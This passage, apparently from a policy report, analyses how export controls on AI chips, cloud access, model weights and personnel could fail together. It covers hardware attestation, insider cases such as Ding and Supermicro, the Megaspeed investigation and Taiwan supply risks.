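5. The person checking confirms both signatures, compares the fingerprint with the manufacturer's list of approved firmware, and makes sure the manufacturer has not withdrawn the certificate.

The method is attractive for export controls because the person checking does not have to trust the chip's owner. But nearly every step depends on the manufacturer's keys. The manufacturer signs the certificate, the approved list and the list of withdrawals, and it often runs the online service that does the checking.

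Three of the four controls could come to rely on this procedure. For the weight control, an AI company can encrypt its weights and release the decryption key only to a chip that passes the check. Nvidia has sold chips with this feature, which it calls confidential computing, since the H100. For the cloud control, a data centre could use signed reports to show an inspector what kind of software a customer had run, without revealing the customer's data. For the chip control, a company or agency could confirm a chip's location by measuring how quickly it answers servers in known places.

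The location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a server. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers in *t* milliseconds is at most 100 × *t* kilometres away, allowing for the round trip. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. An answer in 10 milliseconds would rule Shenzhen out. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. The check assumes that the answer came from the chip in question, and the only assurance of that is the chip's secret key.

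Several kinds of failure are possible, and they differ greatly in reach.

| What fails | What it could affect | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's secret key | Reports in that chip's name | Withdraw one certificate, once somebody notices |
| The design of one generation of chips | All three uses, on every chip of that design | New firmware, or new chips if the flaw is in the hardware |
| The manufacturer's master key or firmware-signing key | All three uses, on every chip that relies on the key | New keys, and possibly new hardware |

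Academic researchers have broken protections of this kind more than once. In 2018 a team extracted attestation keys from Intel processors. In 2025 another team extracted them from newer Intel and AMD processors, and showed that this could also undermine the protection of AI work on Nvidia chips in the same servers. The later attack required physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD say they do not promise that their products will withstand such attacks. This limit is a serious weakness for a location check on smuggled chips, because the smuggler has the machine and plenty of time, though it may be reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a reputable cloud company.

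With the earlier illustrative figures, the stolen-weights route opens with probability 0.019 a year if the controls fail independently. Suppose instead that the weight, chip and cloud controls all depended on one manufacturer's keys, and that each year there was a 1% chance of a failure that defeated all three. The probability would rise to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.019, or about 0.029, an increase of about half. Attestation could still be worth having if it made each control much stronger in years without such a failure.

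Little of this shared dependence exists yet. Location checks remain voluntary while the Chip Security Act is pending, and regulators mostly learn about remote use from paper records. The keys would become a major shared cause of failure only if lawmakers and companies built all three checks on them.

Using hardware from several manufacturers does not necessarily make model weights safer, because a thief needs only one copy. Google and Amazon have their own security chips and keys, so a flaw in Nvidia's would not necessarily affect Claude's weights on their hardware. But if Anthropic keeps weights on three kinds of hardware, and each has an independent 2% chance of a breach in a year, the chance that at least one copy leaks is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. It is more useful to have different organizations' keys protect different controls. If Nvidia's keys protected the weights and another organization's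 keys supported the location check, a single stolen key would not defeat both.

### The case for large integrated firms

Large cloud companies can reasonably argue that splitting up their work would make it less safe. They can afford hundreds of security specialists, their own security chips and staff who watch for intrusions around the clock, while a cloud company with a few dozen employees can't.

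Google's chips also change hands less often than Nvidia's. An Nvidia chip may pass from the manufacturer to a server maker, a distributor, a data centre and then a customer, and each transfer gives somebody a chance to lie about the next buyer. If each of those four transfers carried a 3% risk of diversion, the combined risk would be about 11%. The Supermicro indictment concerns one such transfer. Google has traditionally rented out its chips instead of selling them, so most stay in buildings that it controls.

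How much better would an integrated firm have to be? Suppose that separate firms run the chip, cloud and weight controls, each of which fails independently with probability 0.1 a year. An integrated firm halves each rate to 0.05 but adds a chance *s* of a company-wide failure that defeats all three. The stolen-weights route then opens with probability

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.05 × (1 − 0.95²)

This is less than 0.019, the figure for separate firms, as long as *s* is below about 1.4%. For the training route, where the failure of either the chip or the cloud control is enough, the integrated firm is safer as long as *s* is below about 10%. The argument for integration is therefore much stronger where the aim is to stop a barred developer from getting computing power than where controls on computing power are a backup in case weights are stolen.

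A barred developer can also avoid the best-protected companies. Of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue last quarter, $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud and internet companies. The other $47.5 billion, nearly triple the figure a year earlier, came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Growth rates given by secwatch.observer imply that this group's share rose from about 31% to 44% over the year. Strong security at Google or Microsoft therefore protects a shrinking share of Nvidia's chips.

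The best evidence to settle the argument would be the large cloud companies' incident records, sorted by cause and showing which systems each intruder reached. If break-ins that began in office software or customer accounts usually stopped there, the operations coupling is weak and the large firms have a good case. Even a sample of 40 incidents would help. If intruders had reached both customer accounts and the systems around the weights in 3 of them, the beta factor for that pair would be about 0.075, with a plausible range from 0.02 to 0.20.

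Tests could fill some of the gaps in the records. Investigators posing as a front company could try to rent several hundred chips from large and small clouds and compare how many of each refuse. Outside security testers could start with an ordinary employee's account and try to reach a decoy file protected the same way as real weights. It would also help to know whether the people who run customer accounts and the people who guard weights use the same login system, which each company could answer today.

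## Insiders with access to more than one control

A company can put customer accounts and model weights behind separate login systems but give one employee passwords to both. That employee can log in to both systems, which an outside attacker would have to break into separately.

Suppose a thief must get past a building's entrance, a login, an approval step and the staff who watch the logs, with a one-in-five chance at each. An outsider succeeds with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. An employee whose badge and password already open the first two must get past only the approval step and the staff watching the logs, and succeeds with probability 0.04, 25 times as high. The employee probably also knows how the remaining checks work, and colleagues are inclined to believe someone they know.

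Two American smuggling cases show how an insider's position differs from an outside buyer's. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, three defendants allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a California hardware company to ship to China through Thailand. As buyers, they had to get the company to sell to them. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors accuse a co-founder and board member of the seller, who could allegedly get the company's own holds on shipments removed.

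### Vetting as a control and as a support

The personnel control includes vetting, meaning background checks and continuing supervision of people in trusted posts. Vetting also supports the other three controls, because people run them. An administrator can copy weights, an account manager can approve a front company as a customer, and a salesperson or inspector can lie about where servers are.

Bad vetting can start a cascade, as with the recruited engineer who copies the weights, or it can be a shared cause of separate failures. If the vetting office stops making proper checks for a year, it may let a spy join the weights team and a bribable clerk join customer accounts, and catching the spy would leave the clerk in place.

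Suppose that vetting lapses in one year out of ten. In a normal year, an insider has a 1% chance of defeating the weight control and, independently, a 1% chance of defeating the cloud control. In a lapse year, both chances rise to 10%. Each control then fails through an insider in 1.9% of years on average. If those failures were independent, both would happen in the same year about once in 2,800 years. Because a lapse weakens both controls in the same year, they fail together about once in 900 years, or about three times as often.

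Each employer does its own vetting, so a lapse at a server maker does not let anyone into an AI company. However, many private employers rely on much the same search of criminal records, past jobs and degrees, and a recruit with a clean past will pass it at all of them.

Hiring checks also do little about founders, or about people who become a risk after they are hired. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the board member in the Supermicro case, co-founded the company in 1993. He left at the time of an accounting scandal, returned as a consultant in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. Liaw denies the charges, but whether or not they are true, the people who could have refused his return included colleagues of thirty years.

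Screening people by nationality is also unreliable. Deemed-export rules apply only to foreign nationals, and three of the six people charged in the two smuggling cases are American citizens.

### Roles that reach across controls

| Role | Controls within reach | What one person might do |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator at a cloud company that hosts a laboratory's models | Cloud, weight | Hide a front company's rental; copy weights from the servers |
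| Engineer at a firm that designs chips and trains models | Personnel, weight; chip indirectly | Take know-how or weights; pass on designs that help a rival make its own chips |
| Executive of a server maker or reseller | Chip, cloud | Sell to a front company; misstate whom a data centre will serve |
| Official who sees licence files | Chip, cloud, personnel | Warn a buyer of an inspection; reveal what reviewers look for |
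| Outside evaluator with employee-like access | Weight, personnel | Copy weights or learn unpublished methods |

Government officials are involved in more of the controls than other insiders, but mainly have access to information. Their direct power is limited because several agencies review a licence application, and an official cannot move a chip or open a model file. An official's warning can still do a lot of damage, since a smuggler who knows the date of an end-use check has time to fill a warehouse with convincing decoys.

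The cloud administrator has access to fewer controls but may be more dangerous, because one person who can both copy weights and hide a chip rental could supply a stolen model and the chips to run it. Encryption that releases weights only to approved chips would make the copying harder.

The November 2026 rule on remote access creates a new link between the server executive and the cloud control. Under that rule, an executive who lies about a customer may defeat both the chip and cloud controls with the same false statement.

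AI companies give outside evaluators access to their models to test their safety claims independently. An evaluator who works at two rival companies creates a shared point of failure for their weight controls, even if the companies otherwise share few staff. The benefit of independent testing may well exceed this risk, and companies can reduce the risk by letting evaluators query a model and inspect its behaviour without giving them any means of copying it.

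### What known insiders have reached

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). The files described custom chips, networking systems and software for AI supercomputers. Prosecutors said that within weeks of the first thefts he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese AI start-up. By early 2023 he was founding his own AI company in China.

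According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted material from Google's files into a notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. While he was in China in December 2023, a colleague allegedly scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he were at work.

The first indictment charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. Prosecutors later expanded it, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August a federal judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the theft convictions. The judge found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government and called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's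 *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding was appealing by October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. That month the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026).

Ding defeated Google's part of the personnel control but, as far as is known, did not deliver chips or weights to anyone. The stolen designs for chips and computing clusters might eventually help a Chinese company build its own hardware, which would weaken the chip control, but nothing in the judge's description suggests that the thefts had this result.

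The Supermicro case involves much more hardware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names Liaw; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. Prosecutors charged all three with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. The $510 million mentioned earlier is the value of the American-assembled servers allegedly sent on to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

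The alleged scheme had to get past a series of checks:

1. The buyer placed the orders, and false documents named it as the final user.
2. Supermicro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits as the orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove the holds.
3. Chang allegedly helped to manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases showing that the buyer had room for the servers.
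4. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.
5. The conspirators allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, which did not work but looked like the real ones.

Supermicro audited one warehouse in August 2025. When the Commerce Department came to do its own inspection in December, the conspirators allegedly set out some of the same dummies again, after using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers. The details of the holds and the auditor come from *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment.

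A private audit and a government inspection should have been two separate checks, but the same fake servers could pass both because both apparently relied on looking at boxes and labels. Switching on a single server would probably have exposed the fakes.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in March 2027. Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 over an alleged scheme to export AI servers (Prior, 2026).

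Supermicro is not a defendant. After an investigation led by its independent directors, Supermicro (2026) announced in August that it had found no evidence that any "current" senior manager knew of the alleged scheme, or that it had "directly" sold controlled products to "known" restricted parties. Neither finding contradicts the indictment, because Liaw had already left and prosecutors allege indirect sales through a buyer that hid the real customers. The company did dismiss some staff in sales, technical support and business development.

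An earlier internal investigation, in 2024, examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to evade export controls. Gerut points out that, if the prosecutors' dates are right, the scheme was under way at the time.

As far as the charges show, this case involved only the chip control. But several checks within that control failed, and on a scale that could matter to a frontier developer.

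On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in the executive conference room. They concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, Alfozan had no authority to enter the room and OpenAI's security staff later found a second recorder in his bag. He faces up to five years in prison. Ifeng, a Chinese news site, reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty.

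An OpenAI engineer was arrested for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). His building badge was apparently enough to get him within reach of the room, which he had no permission to use. The room is used to discuss unpublished research and dealings with governments, so the recorder threatened the personnel control. Whether that control failed depends on whether anyone outside the company heard a recording. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

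### How far to trust three cases

None of the three cases involved stolen weights or reached all four controls. Ding reached one, or two if his chip files count. The alleged Supermicro scheme reached one, and the recorder at most one. This is mild evidence against the idea that a single insider would defeat all four controls at once. Insiders seem to pursue a specific gain, such as money from servers or material for a start-up, and have little reason to attack the other controls.

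However, three cases are very few. Even if they were a random sample, finding no weight theft among them would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with weight theft occurring in as many as 63% of all such cases.

Court cases are not a random sample of insiders, because they include only those who were noticed. Smuggled servers take up warehouse space and leave invoices, and the list of cases keeps growing. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reported another indictment on 8 December. Someone who copies weights may leave no such trail. The judge's description of Ding's thefts also suggests this bias, since a more organized thief might not have been caught.

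It is hard to tell whether detected insiders have access to fewer controls than undetected ones. An insider who tampers with two controls leaves traces in two places, which should make detection more likely. But a person with authority over both may also control the records that would reveal the tampering. Security staff could help settle this by using company logs to publish how many suspected insiders they had investigated, including cases that never went to court, and which systems each could open.

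The time before discovery varied widely too. OpenAI found its recorder in about two days. Ding's uploads continued for about eleven months, and the alleged Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, well over two years before the charges.

### Separating duties

The usual defence is separation of duties, which divides a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, one person requests a copy of the weights, another approves the request, and a third reviews logs that neither of the first two can edit. A stricter version, the two-person rule, requires two people to act together each time.

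Suppose 50 people at an AI company have access to its model weights, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of being willing to steal them. The table compares four arrangements, assuming that a willing thief always succeeds unless the theft requires a second person, and that two willing thieves find each other.

| Arrangement | Chance of a theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can act alone | 4.9% |
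| Two people must act together | 0.12% |
| Two must act together, but one thief in ten can persuade or deceive a colleague | 0.6% |
| Two must act together, but any of five managers can order them to | 0.6% |

In the second row, the two-person rule cuts the risk to about one-fortieth. Either modest collusion or five managers who can override the rule would raise that reduced risk fivefold, assuming each manager is as likely as anyone else to steal.

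These figures concern only one control. To make two controls less likely to fail together, the duties also have to be given to different people. If the same two administrators approve copies of the weights and large customer accounts, a corrupt pair can defeat both controls, even if the company strictly enforces the two-person rule. Similarly, a corrupt licensing official can defeat two controls if the same official reviews a sale and chooses which buyers to inspect.

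Separation has drawbacks. Researchers use the weights every day, and if a company required two signatures for each experiment, people would soon share passwords or approve requests without reading them. It is more practical to let one person run a model and require two to copy it elsewhere. Each approver may also assume that the other has looked carefully, a danger related to Sagan's argument about guards.

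Collusion can also cross company boundaries, and one company's internal rules can do little about a group with access to several. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, the buyer's executives worked with the seller's managers, although the chip control depends on the seller checking the buyer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes a charge that three engineers conspired to steal secrets from Google and other technology firms and sent confidential data to places including Iran.

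A shared manager can undo the separation without recruiting anyone. A compliance officer's authority to stop a shipment has little effect if a senior vice president of business development can get the hold removed. After the indictment, Supermicro had its acting chief compliance officer report to the general counsel, who was also leading a review of the compliance programme. This should make compliance more independent of sales, though both presumably still answer to the same chief executive.

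At most companies, the people who run two different controls ultimately report to the same person, whether the chief executive or someone lower down. The controls are less likely to fail together if that person cannot lift a hold or approve a copy of the model weights without creating a record that someone outside the reporting line, such as the board's audit committee, will read.

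## The Megaspeed case, traced through the controls

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought Nvidia hardware and agreed to supply computing power to customers including a subsidiary of the Chinese technology firm Alibaba, so the chip and cloud controls both applied to one customer. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed for possible export violations. The company denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls.

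### The sequence of events

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a joint account on 16 November 2026. The other dates below come from the companies, officials and the press. Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, is not related to Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce notices suspicious activity and opens an investigation | Joint statement |
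| Late 2024 | American authorities seek records on Megaspeed | Nvidia's general counsel |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspect Megaspeed's site and interview Alice Huang | Joint statement |
| After the inspection | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Joint statement |
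| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel emails the Commerce agents; Justice then asks Commerce to pause | Press report |
| 30 August 2025 | Alice Huang leaves Megaspeed | Megaspeed |
| 12 November 2026 | Jensen Huang resigns from Nvidia | Press reports |
| 23 November 2026 | Nvidia's board reinstates him; BIS blacklists Megaspeed and six other companies | Nvidia; BIS |
| 8 December 2026 | PBS News reports an indictment | Allegation, untested in court |

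The two departments announced no charges against Megaspeed in November. Authorities had still filed none by 7 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). A day later, PBS News reported the indictment of a Chinese chief executive who allegedly diverted Nvidia chips while working on Megaspeed's behalf.

Estimates of Megaspeed's size differ because they measure different things. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) gives reported purchases of $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion since 2023, for more than 136,000 chips. Reuters reviewed internal records totalling $13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). That total covers 110 contract approvals, including deposits, loans and data-centre agreements,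 so it is not a count of chips delivered. If the 136,000 chips in the smaller estimate were comparable to H200s, they would be nearly 180 times the number that triggers the November 2026 rule on remote access.

### One vendor's records

The chip control was meant to keep advanced hardware from reaching China or a Chinese-owned buyer abroad. Until November 2026, exporters needed no licence to send such chips to a Singapore company without a Chinese parent, so Nvidia's screening was the first barrier. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted hardware to a buyer it thought was sending chips on to China or would do so, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was such a buyer. His assurance depends on how thoroughly Nvidia checked, because a company that checks its customers less closely will suspect fewer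 of them.

Commerce says it spotted the suspicious activity through its own monitoring, which would mean the initial detection did not depend on Nvidia. But the investigators turned to Nvidia's records to find out what Megaspeed had bought, and the Justice Department later did the same. Nvidia has received subpoenas as a witness and is not the focus of the investigation, according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). Prosecutors reportedly also want information about diverted Supermicro products. Supermicro says Megaspeed has never been its customer, so evidence in one case should not count as evidence in the other.

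Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of the May 2025 request. That was quick, but the timing suggests that the company acted on the government's suspicion rather than its own. If so, Nvidia's screening and the government's monitoring together produced only one warning.

A "no sell" list also binds only the company that keeps it. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an $804 million order for Nvidia-based systems from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2023. Megaspeed's records cover 2024 and 2025, so the order may predate Nvidia's ban. Still, a customer Nvidia refuses can try a server maker instead. Other sellers check the Entity List, and Megaspeed did not appear there until about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

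### When renting is lawful

The cloud control could catch very little in 2024 and 2025 because renting was still lawful. Rules from 2023 did, however, limit shipments of chips that others bought on behalf of Chinese companies.

Two entries in Megaspeed's records show how small that distinction can be. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, for 615 computing systems. The other is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems. Both work out at about $3.45 million per system, so the deposit seems to have covered the full price of the machines. If it did, Apex was paying for hardware that Megaspeed would own and Apex's side would use. This may be an ordinary way to finance a data centre, but investigators would want to know whether Megaspeed was buying the chips on Alibaba's behalf.

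Alibaba says it has never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions. The records do not identify who used the computing power, and they do not show Chinese companies logging in remotely or hardware reaching China.

The gap in the cloud control could also have weakened the chip control. Renting chips to Chinese companies was legal, so a Singapore firm with Chinese customers had a legitimate reason to order tens of thousands of them, and a smuggler could have given the same reason. But the gap may also have reduced smuggling, because a developer that can rent chips legally has less need to pay a smuggler. The public evidence does not show which effect was larger.

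The June 2025 site inspection had a related limit. Inspectors can count servers and compare serial numbers, but a server looks the same whether a bank in Singapore or an AI company in Hangzhou is using it. Megaspeed could therefore have passed a perfect inspection while Chinese developers used every chip. The joint statement does not give the result of the inspection.

Both controls therefore depended on knowing who Megaspeed's customers were, and Megaspeed was the main source of that information. Under the test, the root cause would be a false or incomplete description of the customers, and the coupling factor is everyone's reliance on the company's account. Investigators have not publicly established that Megaspeed gave such a description, but the coupling existed even if the company was honest.

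### Weights and people

No public report connects Megaspeed with stolen model weights, so the weight control appears to have been unaffected. However, a large supply of chips in the wrong hands would still have weakened the backup to that control, which is that a thief needs enough chips to run stolen weights.

The link to the personnel control is a possible conflict of interest. Jensen Huang has admitted a relationship with Alice Huang, which could have affected how Nvidia screened her company if he had any influence over that screening. He told the Senate that he never gave her sensitive or confidential information. Allegations that she worked for Chinese intelligence remain unproven, and Beijing rejects them, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

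| Control | What it should have caught | Main source of information | Public evidence | Effect of another control's weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Hardware bound for China or a Chinese-owned buyer | Nvidia's records; Commerce's monitoring; one site inspection | Allegations of diversion, none proven | Lawful renting gave large orders an innocent explanation |
| Cloud | Very little before November 2026 | Megaspeed's customer records | Large contracts with Alibaba's subsidiary; actual users unknown | Weak checks on chip buyers left their customers unexamined |
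| Weight | Theft of a model | AI companies' security staff | No reported theft | More chips available to run a stolen model |
| Personnel | Leaks and conflicts of interest | Nvidia's staff and executives | A possible conflict; no proven leak | None known |

### Where a second check existed

Singapore's police used their own legal powers to investigate a different offence, suspected false declarations over server purchases. They found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed such offences, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed. Singapore has barred her from returning and is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

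That inquiry could have continued even if Washington had dropped the case, which makes it the clearest example of independence here. Its result was also more cautious than American suspicions might have suggested, as an independent check sometimes should be. However, the two governments inspected the servers jointly in June 2025, so they do not have separate inspections to compare.

Malaysia's response was less independent. A day after BIS announced the blacklisting, the Malaysian trade ministry said that every data centre in the country would be advised not to host or serve the seven companies (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). This closes off some places where they could put servers, but it relies on Washington's judgement. BIS cited only a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Megaspeed Added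 to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*).

Reuters added new information by reviewing contract records from inside the customer's business, while much of the government's evidence came from the vendor. Press coverage also prompted the joint statement, in which the departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reports. But some of that coverage relied on unnamed officials, so the press was only partly independent of the agencies it was checking.

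Congress has questioned Nvidia separately. House members interviewed Huang for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and he testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. He told the House that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (ABC News, *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe*, 2026). He conceded to the Senate that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026), though in 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, also told lawmakers about the late-2024 records request, so Congress too has relied partly on the vendor for information.

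### Nvidia's board and the White House

Nvidia's board briefly acted as a check on its chief executive, Jensen Huang. It opened an independent investigation of him in early November, and he resigned on 12 November. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, replaced him for 11 days. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. According to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026), the board said that input from senior levels of the government had made it confident that his return posed no national security risk.

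The board needed the government's help because a company cannot assess foreign intelligence by itself. But President Trump had publicly called for Huang's return the day before the vote. According to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, Trump also said that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, and urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of export compliance. The officials who advised the board answered to a president who wanted Huang back, so their advice was a weak independent check, even though it may have been correct.

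Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. The board's new committee on national security and export controls matters more with Huang back in charge, because compliance staff can use it to raise a concern that involves him.

### A hand-off in place of a second check

The Commerce and Justice Departments both nominally examined Megaspeed, but Justice seems to have largely replaced Commerce. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report on how this happened. In August 2025 Teter emailed the Commerce agents to say that Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who, according to a Commerce official, told them to keep handling the case strictly according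 to procedure. Some officials thought the contact had violated the rules and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

The joint statement confirms that Justice took the lead but mentions neither the emails nor a pause. The reported order of events does not prove that Teter's emails caused the change. Prosecutors have ordinary reasons to want one team in charge, since two teams questioning the same witnesses can get conflicting statements. If the emails risked tainting the case, moving it may have protected it. BIS's agents were also badly overloaded.

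When Commerce hands a case over to Justice, diversion can be more likely to go undetected than if both investigated. Suppose, for illustration, that Commerce would miss a real case of diversion 40% of the time and Justice 25% of the time. If they investigated independently, both would miss it 10% of the time. If Justice took over completely, the miss rate would be 25%, which is lower than for Commerce alone but two and a half times the rate for two independent investigations.

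The loss is much smaller if both departments depend on the same records. Suppose 20% of diversions leave no trace in Nvidia's files, and the departments' other mistakes are independent. Working in parallel, they would both miss about 21% of cases, while Justice alone would miss 25%. A second source of information, such as the customer's contracts, would then help more than a second team reading Nvidia's files.

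A pause could also delay blacklisting. BIS can help blacklist a company because of a risk, without proving a crime. The committee that decides has members from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, according to BIS. Other departments could have pressed for a listing, though presumably they would have relied on Commerce's evidence. The 17-month gap may have had another cause, since BIS added no companies to the list for much of that time.

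Commerce Secretary Lutnick has agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee, which has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear on 17 December. Senators could ask him when the Justice Department requested the pause, which work stopped, and whether anyone had already proposed blacklisting Megaspeed.

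## Outside shocks: a Taiwan crisis and cheaper routes to capable models

The shared causes considered so far arise from agencies, companies and their staff. A war or a technical advance comes from outside them, and it can affect controls that share no staff, budget or law. All four controls assume that advanced chips are scarce and that a barred developer can't easily get a frontier model any other way.

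### How much still depends on Taiwan

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking depend on what counts as advanced. A Bloomberg Economics study, reprinted in Insurance Journal (2026), puts the island at 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, using 2024 data. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips to one Taiwanese company, TSMC. The higher figure is the better guide for AI because TSMC handles nearly all leading-edge fabrication and packaging, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026).

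Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, may be harder to move out of Taiwan than chip fabrication. CNA's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the United States depends on Taiwan more than before because TSMC does almost all of this work. Processors made in Arizona would not help in a crisis if they still had to be packaged in Taiwan.

TSMC's first Arizona factory was increasing its output of 4-nanometre chips in July 2026, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). The newest AI chips from Nvidia and Google use the more advanced 3-nanometre process. TSMC has finished building a second Arizona factory and expects volume production there from the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's report on the company's October earnings call, *台积电法说会* (2026). A third factory should receive its equipment in September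 2027. Altogether, TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in 12 American chip and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

But over the next few years TSMC plans to build 13 advanced factories and packaging plants in Taiwan, compared with five or six abroad. The research firm IDC, cited by SemiMedia, expects contract chipmaking capacity of all kinds to grow by 8.4% a year in the United States and 2.8% in Taiwan between 2025 and 2029. At those rates, American capacity would take about 13 years to double relative to Taiwan's. Taiwan's economics minister has said that the United States is unlikely to match TSMC's capacity on the island (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026)). He has an interest in saying so, but TSMC's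 building plans support his claim.

### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

A Taiwan crisis could take several forms, with different effects on chips. CSIS's *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* defines a quarantine as an operation led by law enforcement to control sea or air traffic, and a blockade as a primarily military one. According to CSIS, other countries would not see a quarantine as an act of war, and threats alone might persuade most shipping companies to comply.

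| | Quarantine | Blockade | Invasion and a US-China war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads it | Chinese coast guard | Chinese military | Chinese military |
| Chips leaving Taiwan | Some, subject to Chinese inspection | Few or none | None; factories may be damaged |
| World output in the first year | No separate estimate | Down 5.3% | Down 9.6% |
| American output | No separate estimate | Down 3.2% | Down 6.6% |
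| Chinese output | No separate estimate | Down 8.9% | Down 11% |

Bloomberg's estimates assume that the blockade or war lasts a year, but Bloomberg expects a real blockade to end much sooner.

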